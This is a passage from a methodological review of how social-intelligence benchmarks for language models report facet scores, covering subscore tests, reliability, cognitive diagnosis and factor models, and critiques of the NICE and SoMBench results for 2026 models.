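| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |

Science fails even though it is a different subject from social studies, because candidates who do well in one tend to do well in the other, and the total is based on four times as many questions.

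In educational testing, subscores fail more often than they pass. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams in use, in which 16 had no subscore that passed and the other nine had only some. Simulations in the same research suggested that a subscore needs about 20 items and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for unreliability. According to Meijer and colleagues, 10 items were too few even when that correlation was only 0.7.

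Some tests do much better. In *Validation of the StimQ2*, Cates, Roby and colleagues (2023) applied Haberman's test to a questionnaire about how parents stimulate young children's learning, and by their figures 16 of 20 subscores pass. For parents of infants, the subscore for talking with the child passes easily (0.719 against 0.518), but the one for teaching activities fails badly (0.377 against 0.758). Each subscore therefore needs checking, even in a test where most of them pass.

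Evidence that two abilities are distinct isn't enough to justify reporting a separate score for each. In *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning*, Bielikowicz, Pawlukowska and colleagues (2026) found that a factor model with two traits fitted students' answers better than a model with one. Yet the total score predicted satisfaction better than the satisfaction score did (0.799 against 0.709), and it also predicted self-confidence better than the self-confidence score did.

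Builders can estimate whether a facet score will be worth reporting before they finish a benchmark. In *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, Feinberg and Wainer (2014) used simulations to derive a shortcut for this estimate, and it agreed with Haberman's test on all 12 subscores they checked from two exams.

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

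The equation again uses the corrected correlation, and a subscore is worth reporting if its value exceeds 1. A 12-item dimension with a reliability of 0.70 meets this criterion if its correlation with the rest is below about 0.76. A two-item facet with a reliability of 0.28 would need a correlation below about 0.44, although the equation may not hold for scores that unreliable.

Correlations that low may be rare among language models. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 4,272 models on 56 subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.92. If a social facet correlated that strongly with the rest of its benchmark, it would need a reliability of about 0.91 to pass, which would take more than 50 items if 12 items give a reliability of 0.70.

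### How often benchmarks check

Most benchmarks report subscores anyway. The codebook for *Measuring what Matters* records 363 cases with scores for subsets of the items and 91 without. Some of these subsets group items by difficulty rather than by ability. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare any of their results. Even if all 71 reported subscores, at least four-fifths of the benchmarks with subscores used neither.

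*Measuring what Matters* recommends measuring each part of a composite ability separately, and reporting and justifying the number of items. When the budget is fixed, the first recommendation makes the second harder to follow, because every extra facet leaves fewer items for the rest.

Haberman's test is also hard to apply when a benchmark has been run on only a few models. The test depends on correlations across test-takers, and an observed correlation of 0.7 among five models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.98. With 20 models, as in SoMBench, the interval is still 0.37 to 0.87. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the standard version of the test ignores this uncertainty.

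### Repeated runs

Running a model several times on the same items is useful for measuring how much its answers fluctuate, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other items. Three runs on 12 items produce 36 answers, and putting 36 into the standard error formula instead of 12 shrinks the error at 43% correct from 14 points to 8. The smaller error is misleading because the model has still answered only 12 different items.

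Repeated runs of a model shouldn't be counted as separate models either. For the repeated runs on NICE, Qi and colleagues set each model to always pick its most probable next word. They reported a significant difference between the models' average of 0.751 and the human average of 0.704 (t = 3.80, p < 0.001), with 26.9 degrees of freedom. In this kind of test, the degrees of freedom can't exceed the number of observations minus two. That maximum is 17 for five models and 14 people, but 27 for 15 runs and 14 people, so Qi and colleagues seem to have counted every run as a separate model.

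A rough recalculation from the published averages, with each model counted once, gives a t of about 2.5 with six degrees of freedom and a p-value just under 0.05. The models may well be ahead of these 14 people, but the evidence is much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

### The lowest of many scores

Readers of an error profile tend to look for the lowest score, but some score will be lowest even if the model has no particular weakness. If a model had a true score of 75% on each of 11 dimensions, with 12 items per dimension, its lowest observed score would average about 54% and would be 50% or less nearly half the time. GPT-5.5's 36.1% on communication is harder to attribute to chance.

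Testing many facets makes the problem worse. If the same model were tested on 34 facets with four items each, it would get at most one item right in nearly two of the facets, on average. A developer who trained the model to improve on those facets would be trying to fix weaknesses that don't exist. The training would also appear to work, because the model would probably score higher on new items even if it hadn't changed.

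A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of scores. With 11 dimensions of 12 items, a score then has to be about 36 points below 75% to count as a weakness, compared with 25 points for a dimension chosen in advance. This reduces false alarms but misses many real weaknesses. When more items can be written, it is better to identify a suspected weakness with the first set and test it with a new set.

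Developers can also adjust a score for its unreliability by moving it towards the average:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose models average 75% on a four-item facet with a reliability of 0.44, and one model scores 25%. The best estimate of its true score is 53%, which is still low but much less alarming.

### Uncertainty over items and over models

Suppose five models get 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 of the same 12 communication items right, for an average of 43%. Treating the models as a sample gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Treating the items as a sample instead could give a margin of up to 28 points if the models mostly fail the same items.

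The narrow margin is the uncertainty about how other, similar models would do on these 12 items. The wide one covers how these five models would do on other communication items, which is what someone choosing among the models needs to know. A claim that language models in general are weak at communication has to allow for both.

Testing more models narrows only the first margin. If three of the 12 items have debatable answer keys, a hundred models will lose marks on the same three. Sinharay and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in education, where people assume that averaging subscores based on few items over a whole school cancels out the errors.

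### More items, fewer facets or borrowed information

Writing more items is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. Twenty items for each of NICE's 34 facets would make 680, about five times the present number. Detecting ten-point gaps on every facet between models that disagree on 20% of items would take about 5,000 items across all facets. New scenarios help more than extra questions about existing ones. A company that cares about one facet, such as noticing callers' unstated needs, could write 150 items for that facet only.

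Combining facets gives each score more items without requiring new ones. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of merging "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into one score. NICE's items could support 11 dimension scores better than 34 facet scores, and four category scores, with 24 to 49 items each, better still. But broader scores give a vaguer diagnosis. A developer can't tell from a low score for social interaction whether to work on communication or on keeping a stable personality.

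Test designers can also keep the separate scores and make each one more accurate by using information from the others. One candidate in the teachers' exam module scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from her mathematics score alone, 18.3 from her total alone, and 14.4 from a weighted combination of the two. For science, the accuracy of prediction was 0.72 from the subscore, 0.79 from the total, and 0.83 from such a combination.

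Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They estimate each model's general ability and its ability in each subject, and penalise subject estimates that are far from the general one. Without a penalty, each subject's estimates depend only on its own items, so they are noisy for subjects with few items. An unlimited penalty would make the ranking of models the same in every subject, which would hide real differences. They choose a penalty between these extremes by checking how well the estimates predict held-out answers.

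In Xie and colleagues' simulations with 100 models and 18 subjects, this gave more accurate subject scores than treating the subjects separately, at every level of difference between subjects they tested. Complete pooling did equally well when the subjects were similar, but worse when they differed. On the MMLU data, the model rankings for most subjects were almost identical to the ranking by general ability, but the ranking for college mathematics was quite different (a correlation of 0.44). When Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

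Diagnosis is meant to find exceptions like college mathematics, but borrowing can hide them when a facet has few items. A model that is excellent in general but actually bad at detecting lies would get too high an estimate for that facet, because four wrong answers there can't outweigh more than a hundred right ones elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on a benchmark as small as NICE. The smallest subject had 50 items in the simulations and 91 in MMLU. In the error bounds that Xie and colleagues prove, accuracy depends on the number of models or the number of items, whichever is smaller. With only five models, those bounds don't guarantee any gain from borrowing. Adding models would help only if they differed from one another, and about 98% of the 4,272 models in the MMLU data were community-made variants, mostly of a small set of closely related originals.

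## Statistical models of the facets behind the answers

An ordinary facet score counts each error against the facet the item is labeled with, even if the item also requires other abilities. Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, instead estimate which of the required facets a test-taker probably lacks. These models assume the list of facets is correct, so testing whether the facets are distinct requires other methods, mostly based on correlations.

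### Items that need more than one facet

Suppose Paul's colleagues are planning a surprise party for him on Friday. He asks Nina whether she is free that evening, and a language model has to choose her answer. The model needs belief tracking, to see that Paul doesn't know about the party, and norm knowledge, to see that Nina shouldn't spoil the surprise. If it chooses "Yes, I'll be at your party", it may lack either skill.

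A Q-matrix is a table that shows which facets each item requires, with a 1 for each required facet and a 0 for the others.

| Item | Belief tracking | Norm knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Does Paul know about the party? | 1 | 0 |
| Is it rude to tell someone about his own surprise party? | 0 | 1 |
| What should Nina say to Paul? | 1 | 1 |

One of the simplest cognitive diagnosis models is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a test-taker either has a facet or lacks it, and needs every facet listed for an item:

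η = Π αₖ^qₖ

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here αₖ is 1 if the test-taker has facet k and 0 otherwise, and qₖ is the item's entry for that facet in the Q-matrix. The product η is 1 if the test-taker has all the required facets and 0 if any is missing. The slip s is the chance of a wrong answer when the test-taker has them all, and the guess g is the chance of a right answer when at least one is missing.

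Suppose the slip is 0.1, the guess is 0.25, and all four combinations of facets are equally likely at first. The language model gets the question about Nina's answer wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 if it has both facets and 0.75 otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure, then dividing by the sum of these products, gives the second column of numbers below. The model then correctly says that Paul doesn't know about the party, which has a probability of 0.9 with belief tracking and 0.25 without it.

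| Facets the model has | At first | After the wrong answer | After the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Belief tracking only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Norm knowledge only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

After the wrong first answer, each facet has a 0.64 probability of being missing, so the error doesn't show which one to work on. After the correct second answer, the probability that belief tracking is missing falls to 0.33, and the probability that norm knowledge is missing rises to 0.76, although the second question didn't involve norms. If the model had got the second question wrong too, the probability for norm knowledge would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.53, because missing belief tracking would have been enough to explain both errors.

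A question that tests norm knowledge directly, without requiring the other facet, would still give better evidence. If the model failed that question too, the probability that it lacks norm knowledge would reach 0.96. Without such a question, some profiles cannot be distinguished. A model with only norm knowledge and a model with neither facet should fail the same two questions, so the last two rows of the table stay equal.

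The calculation also depends heavily on the Q-matrix. If its author forgot that Nina's answer requires norm knowledge, the same two answers would give a probability of 0.68 that belief tracking is missing and would leave norm knowledge at 0.50. A developer would then train belief tracking, which the model probably already has.

DINA's assumption that an item requires all of its labelled skills is also strong. *SkillEval* describes an instruction-following item labelled with two skills, meeting word-count constraints and adapting dialogue in Urdu. Language models with only the first skill passed it 97% of the time, compared with 93% for those with both skills and 42% for those with only the second. Some social items probably don't require every labelled skill either. A language model might infer that a friend is upset from her tone, or from the fact that she had an exam that morning. A related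 statistical model called DINO requires only one of the labelled skills, and more general models allow each skill to contribute partially.

The number of possible profiles doubles with each added facet. Two facets give four profiles, NICE's 11 dimensions give 2,048, and its 34 facets give about 17 billion, far too many for 137 items to distinguish.

### Cognitive diagnosis of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, introduced FinCDM, a framework for diagnosing financial knowledge. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA itself to answers to competition mathematics problems. *SkillEval* used a neural network that estimates each skill on a scale from 0 to 1.

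| | Kuang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *SkillEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accounting | Mathematics | Five general benchmarks |
| Language models | 30 | 2,765 | 3,811 |
| Items | 210 | 903 | 9,523 |
| Skills | 70 | 28 | 100 |
| Source of the Q-matrix | Three experts | Clusters of similar texts, revised using models' answers | GPT-4o-mini |

Kuang and colleagues took the most care with the Q-matrix. They derived 70 concepts from the syllabus of China's accountancy exam, and three experts wrote three questions for each concept. Two experts then labelled every question again, and all three discussed any disagreement. Five auditing specialists also labelled six questions that Claude 3.5 had failed, without seeing the original labels, and 28 of their 30 labels matched the originals. The sample was small and covered only two concepts, but a blind check like this is stronger evidence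 than asking people whether they approve of an existing label.

The estimates built on this Q-matrix are less convincing. GLM4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and mastered 40 of the 70 concepts, more than any other model. One version of Doubao answered 84% correctly but mastered only 34. If GLM4 had answered every question on its 40 concepts correctly, it would have got only about 12 of the other 90 questions right. Such a sharp split is possible but seems unlikely. The method represents both questions and concepts by a smaller set of hidden skills, so it may have credited a model with one concept because of its success on another. Kuang and colleagues report that the method reproduces 94% of the models' answers, compared with 71% and 75% for two alternatives. But they fitted the method to these same answers, so the figure doesn't show that it could predict new ones.

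To avoid manual labelling, Liu and colleagues converted each problem and its solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar problems into 28 clusters, and had Gemini 3 Pro help to name the skill behind each cluster. This gave a first Q-matrix with one skill per problem. Their algorithm then changed entries that models' answers contradicted. One problem, on finding a curve's smallest distance from the origin, was first labelled "range of functions". The algorithm added "solve equations", which the solution does require. The same approach might reveal that a social item labelled as empathy also needs knowledge of a custom.

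However, a skill that the algorithm infers from answers may not be the one its name suggests, and the fitted model leaves a good deal unexplained. The average slip was either 0.47 or 0.53 (Liu and colleagues' notation is ambiguous), so models failed about half the time on problems for which they supposedly had every skill. With an average guess of 0.15, a wrong answer raises the probability that a required skill is missing only from 50% to 62–64%, compared with 88% under the slip and guess of the party example.

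Their simulations indicate how many items such a diagnosis needs. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, and slip and guess probabilities of 0.3, the algorithm recovered at most 61% of the complete skill profiles. Doubling the number of items raised this to 94%, while tripling the number of models from 1,000 to 3,000 made almost no difference.

### When a language model writes the Q-matrix

*SkillEval* has the largest Q-matrix of the three, and people checked only a sample of it. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for each item, producing 13,276 different descriptions, and a clustering program merged these into 100 skills. Three engineers then examined 780 skill-item pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. The engineers judged only whether the listed skills were needed, and nobody checked for missing ones. In the party example, a missing skill pointed to the wrong facet.

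The labels also depend on what the labelling model is given. When GPT-4o-mini labelled mathematics and science items twice from the question alone, the two sets overlapped by 0.73, where 1 is complete overlap. The overlap fell to 0.37 when one run also included the solution. Social items rarely come with a worked solution, so a labeller has to infer how someone would reach the answer. People may reach it in several ways, and a language model may use a different method from any of them.

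Merging the descriptions can group different kinds of tasks under one skill. One cluster, called "truthfulness of nested statements", contains 1,880 items, about a fifth of the total. It includes both logic puzzles about who is lying and stories in which the model must judge what caused an event. A social benchmark would need to separate these, because a model can solve a puzzle about liars without understanding why people lie.

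*SkillEval* reports that its skill estimates are very stable, with estimates of the same skill correlating at 0.96 on average when the network was retrained from a different random start. But each run used the same Q-matrix, so a wrong label in it would cause the same wrong estimate every time. A more demanding test is whether the estimate for a skill predicts accuracy on new items requiring that skill, beyond what simpler scores predict.

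| Already taken into account | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's overall accuracy | 0.35 |
| Its accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 |
| Its accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 |

The subtasks are the sections into which each benchmark was already divided. Once these are taken into account, the 100 skills add almost nothing. The 0.35 is also less impressive than it looks, since randomly reassigning the new items to skills within each benchmark still gave 0.22. Using the estimates, *SkillEval* predicted a new model's benchmark scores about as well with 20 well-chosen questions as with 100 random ones. This saves money, but it isn't evidence that the skills are real.

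None of these three studies used a benchmark of social intelligence. The closest is MuSR, one of the five benchmarks in *SkillEval*. MuSR has stories about suspects' motives and about where people will look for moved objects.

Applying DINA to NICE would require a new Q-matrix. NICE assigns each item to one facet, so a Q-matrix built from those assignments would have a single 1 in every row, and DINA would do little more than adjust each facet score for slips and guesses. The item with the 180-degree bow would need at least two 1s, for nonverbal communication and customs, and perhaps a third for physical common sense. Five language models would also be far too few to estimate separate slip and guess probabilities for every item.

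### Testing whether two facets are one

DINA will estimate belief tracking and norm knowledge separately even if they are the same ability. The usual evidence that two abilities differ is a pattern of correlations between test scores. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The experts who helped build NICE could judge whether its facets sounded distinct, but not whether models' scores would follow this pattern.

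A factor model describes the pattern mathematically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic form:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one test-taker's scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities called factors, and e is error. The table L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor.

Suppose two tests measure belief tracking and two measure norm knowledge, and each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own ability and 0 on the other. Two tests of the same ability should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation between tests of different abilities should be 0.64 times the correlation between the abilities. If the abilities correlate at 0.3, the tests will correlate at 0.19, and the two pairs will be easy to tell apart. If the abilities correlate at 0.95, the tests will correlate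 at 0.61, and a single factor will explain the scores almost as well as two.

An exploratory factor model estimates every loading freely, so it can reveal groups that nobody expected. A confirmatory model uses a theory to set some loadings to zero in advance. For SoMBench, a researcher could let each of the 17 subdimensions load only on its own dimension, and check whether this fits better than one general factor. They would need many more than the 20 language models in *ZenGen*, because 17 scores have 136 pairwise correlations. The tests of one ability should also differ in format. Otherwise their scores may correlate only because some language models are better at, say, selecting several correct options.

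### Social tests that disagree in humans

Human data are an uncertain guide to which social abilities belong together, because people's scores on different tests of theory of mind often correlate only weakly. In the Strange Stories test, people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, such as a lie or a joke. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person is thinking or feeling. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between the two tests over 27 samples (99.9% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.178), which means that the scores share less than 1% of their variation.

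Unreliable tests lower the observed correlation, but probably not enough to hide a relationship this large. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates the correlation without chance errors. Even if both tests had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.18.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau list studies in which other pairs of tests did not correlate significantly, such as the Strange Stories and a test about animated triangles, or the eyes test and a test of recognising faux pas. In some studies, even different false-belief tasks did not correlate with one another. The participants were people with and without autism, and several of the studies had samples of around 100.

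Gernsbacher and Yergeau also argue that the tests depend heavily on language. They cite one study in which vocabulary accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores, and another in which vocabulary and grammar accounted for nearly half of the variation in eyes test scores. These figures can't both be typical, because the tests' shared dependence on language would then be expected to produce a correlation of around 0.6 between them. Gernsbacher and Yergeau are arguing against the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and they select evidence that supports their case. The average over 27 samples is stronger evidence than the individual studies.

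The low correlation could mean that theory of mind is a collection of separate abilities, or that at least one of the tests measures something else. It weakens the case for a single theory-of-mind score but doesn't show how to divide theory of mind into parts. One of the two tests also depends on photographs, which most social benchmarks for language models don't use.

### Why models' scores rise together

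Across language models, scores on different tests usually correlate much more strongly. Kearns analysed results on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and found an average correlation of 0.64 between subtasks. Earlier studies that he reviews found averages of 0.56 among 29 models and 0.73 among 591.

One reason is that larger models trained on more text tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Suppose that two social abilities are unrelated except that size explains half of the variation in each. They will correlate at 0.5 across models. Someone who treated this as convergent validity would be mistaking the effect of size for a common ability.

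A partial correlation removes the part that size can explain:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. If two facet scores correlate at 0.70 with each other and each correlates at 0.80 with size, the partial correlation is 0.06 / 0.36, or 0.17, so facets that seemed almost the same are fairly distinct once size is controlled for.

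Kearns similarly subtracted from each model's score the score that a curve predicted for its size. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for only part of the agreement. Other aspects of training can also raise many scores together. For example, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions may improve its results on every test with a strict answer format.

The original correlations varied widely despite the high average. Two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11. Tasks can therefore remain distinct across a population of models, and benchmark builders can look for similar exceptions among social facets.

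The number of factors is harder to settle because it can depend on how the scores are scaled. When Kearns fitted a factor model to the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was related to model size. He then added size to the factor model and transformed the scores to account for guessing and for slower improvement near 100%. The two largest factors now explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. He attributes much of the improvement to separating size from ability, but transforming the scores without including size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. The transformation therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. Claims about how many social abilities models have should hold under a reasonable change of scale.

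The correlation between two facets also depends on which models are tested. A mix of small and large models exaggerates how much the facets have in common. Among a few leading models of similar ability, chance accounts for more of the variation in each facet score, which can hide real relationships.

### Mechanisms that different social tasks share

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) instead examined the internals of language models to find out whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning use the same mechanisms. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, such as recognizing that "Can you close the window?" is a request.

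Across 48 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), average accuracy on theory of mind correlated at 0.68 with average accuracy on pragmatics. Theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than general language ability did, after controlling for model size and type of training. General reasoning could still be the common cause, since both kinds of task may need it more than the language tests do.

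The experiment on internal mechanisms used 20 of the models and four sets of material. Each set had items that require theory of mind and control items that don't. In one set, a character has a false belief about where his keys are, while a control story has an out-of-date bus timetable, which is also wrong but isn't a belief. For each set, Tsvilodub and colleagues found the units in each model whose activity differed most between the two kinds of item. They set these units, at most 1% of the total, to zero, and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of units whose activity had barely differed.

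On average, disabling the theory-of-mind units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the comparison units did. It didn't clearly reduce accuracy on general language tests. This is better evidence of a connection between the two abilities than a correlation across models, because the researchers disabled units inside each model and observed the effect on both.

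However, the loss in pragmatics was not clearly greater than the loss in general language ability. Only disabling the units identified with material on false beliefs and on economic games clearly did more damage than disabling the comparison units. Disabling those identified with material on what speakers intend to communicate, which seems closest to pragmatics, did not, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. Disabling the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are, about as much as it harmed the two social abilities. The shared units may therefore partly keep track of people and objects rather than represent minds. The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive, which seems right.

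Even so, the result is directly relevant to SoMBench, which puts recognising intentions under mentalizing and interpreting remarks under strategic navigation. If models use many of the same units for both, a weakness may often affect the two dimensions together, and training on one may improve the other. Two facets that share units can still differ, though. A model could work out that a speaker wants the window closed and still fail to recognise sarcasm, which requires additional abilities.

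Tsvilodub and colleagues also labelled their theory-of-mind tests with the seven categories that SocialArena uses. Including some of these categories improved predictions of models' accuracy, and the percepts category appeared to help most. This shows that the categories differ in difficulty, but two categories can differ in difficulty without measuring separate abilities. For example, if every model scored exactly 20 points lower on percepts than on beliefs, the two scores would correlate perfectly.

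### Whether human categories have to fit models

All of these methods start with categories that psychologists developed for people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends this as a starting point. A nomological network is a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. On this view, "empathy" gets its meaning from its place in the network, so a test measures empathy only if its scores relate to other scores in the expected way.

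Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw the network before writing a benchmark, then build tests for the individual tasks and check whether the correlations across models match the network. Where they don't, researchers revise either the tests or the network. He recommends starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities because users will understand words such as "reasoning" in their human sense. For example, someone who hears that a chatbot has good empathy will expect it to notice distress and respond kindly, whatever its makers meant by the term.

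He contrasts this with a stricter view, on which an ability must exist inside the test-taker and cause the answers. He thinks this is too much to demand of language models at present, because research on their internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours. Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment is a step towards the stricter standard, but disabling up to 1% of a model's units is a crude way to identify one ability.

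Freiesleben acknowledges that when the correlations don't match the network, researchers can't tell whether the test is bad or the human theory doesn't fit. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for a new benchmark, but researchers who keep blaming the benchmark could protect any human theory from contrary evidence. They could reduce this risk by stating in advance which result would make them change the network.

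In his example, he expects reasoning and emotional intelligence to be unrelated, as some research on people suggests. But language models' scores on different tests rise together so strongly that this prediction would probably fail even if both tests were perfect. A fairer prediction is that scores on two reasoning tests will correlate more with each other than with scores on an emotional intelligence test, after controlling for model size and general training.

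There is already some evidence that abilities grouped together in people can be separate in models. Attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind in people, but Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that the two are separable in three small models. Models may also use one mechanism where people use several. Because the human tests agree so poorly with one another, a mismatch with models could also reflect a category that never fitted people well.

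Human categories seem best treated as hypotheses about models. They are useful for writing items and explaining results to users, and some of their structure may carry over because models learn from human writing. But developers who plan to repair one facet of their models need evidence that it is separate from the others in those models.

NICE and SoMBench would allow a good test of whether understanding people and acting well among them are separate abilities in language models, a division that goes back to Thorndike. NICE's communication items are mainly about expressing oneself, while SoMBench's are about interpreting others. If the abilities are separate, SoMBench's communication score should correlate more strongly with NICE's score for social understanding than with its score for communication. Researchers would need to run both benchmarks on a large and varied group of models and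 correct for model size and score reliability. If the two communication scores correlated just as strongly, the division would look doubtful for these models.

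## What the error profiles of 2026 models show

The profiles of leading models from NICE, SoMBench and SocialArena seem to contradict one another, largely because the tests differ. On SoMBench, models do worst at working out what goes on in people's minds. The human judges in SocialArena complain mainly about how models behave. On NICE, models beat people overall but trail them in communication.

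### NICE: a lead over people, with one exception

Qi and colleagues ran their five models on 29 April 2026. Over all 137 items, the models averaged 75.1% and the 14 people averaged 70.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct rankings.

| Dimension | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.6-Plus | Model average | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social perception | 75 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 78 | 79 | 67 |
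| Social understanding | 89 | 67 | 92 | 81 | 75 | 81 | 82 |
| Communication | 36 | 50 | 39 | 44 | 44 | 43 | 52 |
| Emotional utilisation | 100 | 94 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 96 | 83 |
| Relationship management | 82 | 85 | 92 | 85 | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Self-consistency | 81 | 67 | 67 | 81 | 67 | 72 | 58 |
| Observational imitation | 56 | 69 | 72 | 61 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| Adaptive learning | 89 | 67 | 83 | 75 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
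| Sociocultural intelligence | 75 | 58 | 75 | 61 | 67 | 67 | 71 |
| Social responsibility | 100 | 92 | 97 | 81 | 81 | 90 | 73 |
| Moral and ethical intelligence | 81 | 56 | 71 | 79 | 71 | 72 | 73 |

The models' largest leads over people are in social responsibility (17 points), self-consistency (14) and emotional utilisation (13). By a rough recalculation, all three remain statistically significant when each model counts once instead of three times. People clearly lead only in communication, where they scored 51.8% and the models scored 42.8%.

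Qi and colleagues give five reasons for thinking that this is a real and specific weakness:

1. Communication is the lowest dimension for every model, and each model's confidence interval for it lies entirely below the interval for its other items.
2. It doesn't follow overall ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are the best overall and the worst at communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 is the reverse.
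3. The gap is concentrated in certain facets. Models trail people by 52.4 points on multi-turn communication, 24.8 on nonverbal communication and 10.5 on synchrony, or keeping in step with the other person's mood and pace. They lead by 21.2 points on mixed communication and 9.0 on expressing thoughts.
4. The item with the 180-degree bow reveals a recognisable kind of error, giving too much credit for deference.
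5. The errors are stable. For 78% of the 60 combinations of model and item, the model was right in all three runs or wrong in all three. Tossing a coin would give 25%.

### What survives of the communication finding

The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 12 questions. People also did worst on these questions, which had the lowest average rating in NICE for clear wording and sound answer keys (4.0 out of 5). These ratings varied more than those for any other dimension, so a few of the questions may be considerably worse than the average.

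Claude scored 50% on communication and 73% on everything else, but the confidence intervals don't establish a real difference. The communication score comes from 12 items, so its margin is about 28 points either way, and the two intervals overlap once they allow for the choice of questions. GPT-5.5 has a clearer gap, with 36% on communication and 83% on the rest.

The confidence interval for the nine-point gap between models and people runs from 0.8 to 17.1 points, but it was again calculated by counting repeated runs as separate models. Counting each model once gives a p-value of about 0.06, even before any correction for comparing 11 dimensions. Qi and colleagues also point out that the models fall 23.9 points below the three best people, but the best three of any 14 people will include some who were lucky. The people's scores had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, about what chance alone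 could produce on 12 questions if all 14 were equally able.

Stable errors are expected because the models always picked their most probable next word. A model set up this way will usually repeat its answer, whether that answer was marked wrong because of a misreading of the scene, an arbitrary preference between two responses or a debatable answer key.

On the multi-turn communication facet, people scored 52.4 points higher than the models, which works out at 86% versus 33% if every person answered every item. Claude got every item right and Qwen3.6-Plus got none, so the four models other than Claude must have averaged about 17%, which is what guessing would give.

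Communication has twelve items across six facets, an average of two per facet. If multi-turn communication has two, people scored 45.0% on the other ten and the models 44.7%, so almost the whole gap in communication would come from two questions. Claude's first place in communication would also depend on those two, because it would have scored only 40% on the other ten, behind Qwen's 53%. The apparent independence of communication from overall ability could therefore depend on the same two questions.

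Four of the five models did badly on a very small number of questions about extended conversation, which most people answered correctly. This result deserves a follow-up with more questions, especially since Goel and Zhu found that models became less believable and less successful over long chains of scenes. It isn't evidence that leading models in general are poor communicators, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed no weakness on these questions.

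### SoMBench: trouble with beliefs and unstated assumptions

The 20 models tested on SoMBench scored between 42.7% (Qwen3-8B) and 72.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) overall. Mentalizing has the lowest average of the three dimensions, at 65.86%, but the three averages in *ZenGen* are within 3.4 points of one another. That difference is too small to mean much, given how question format affects scores.

The differences between individual task types are much larger. The lowest average is 41.2%, for detecting inconsistent beliefs, followed by 42.4% for inferring the deeper motive behind a desire. The table shows some of the hardest task types and those on which the models' scores differ most.

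| Task type | Dimension | Average | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting inconsistent beliefs | Mentalizing | 41.2% | 28.8 points |
| Recognising what a remark takes for granted | Strategic navigation | 43.6% | 31.4 |
| Predicting how a conflict will escalate | Strategic navigation | 44.2% | 37.0 |
| Reasoning from beliefs and desires to actions | Mentalizing | 45.0% | 15.2 |
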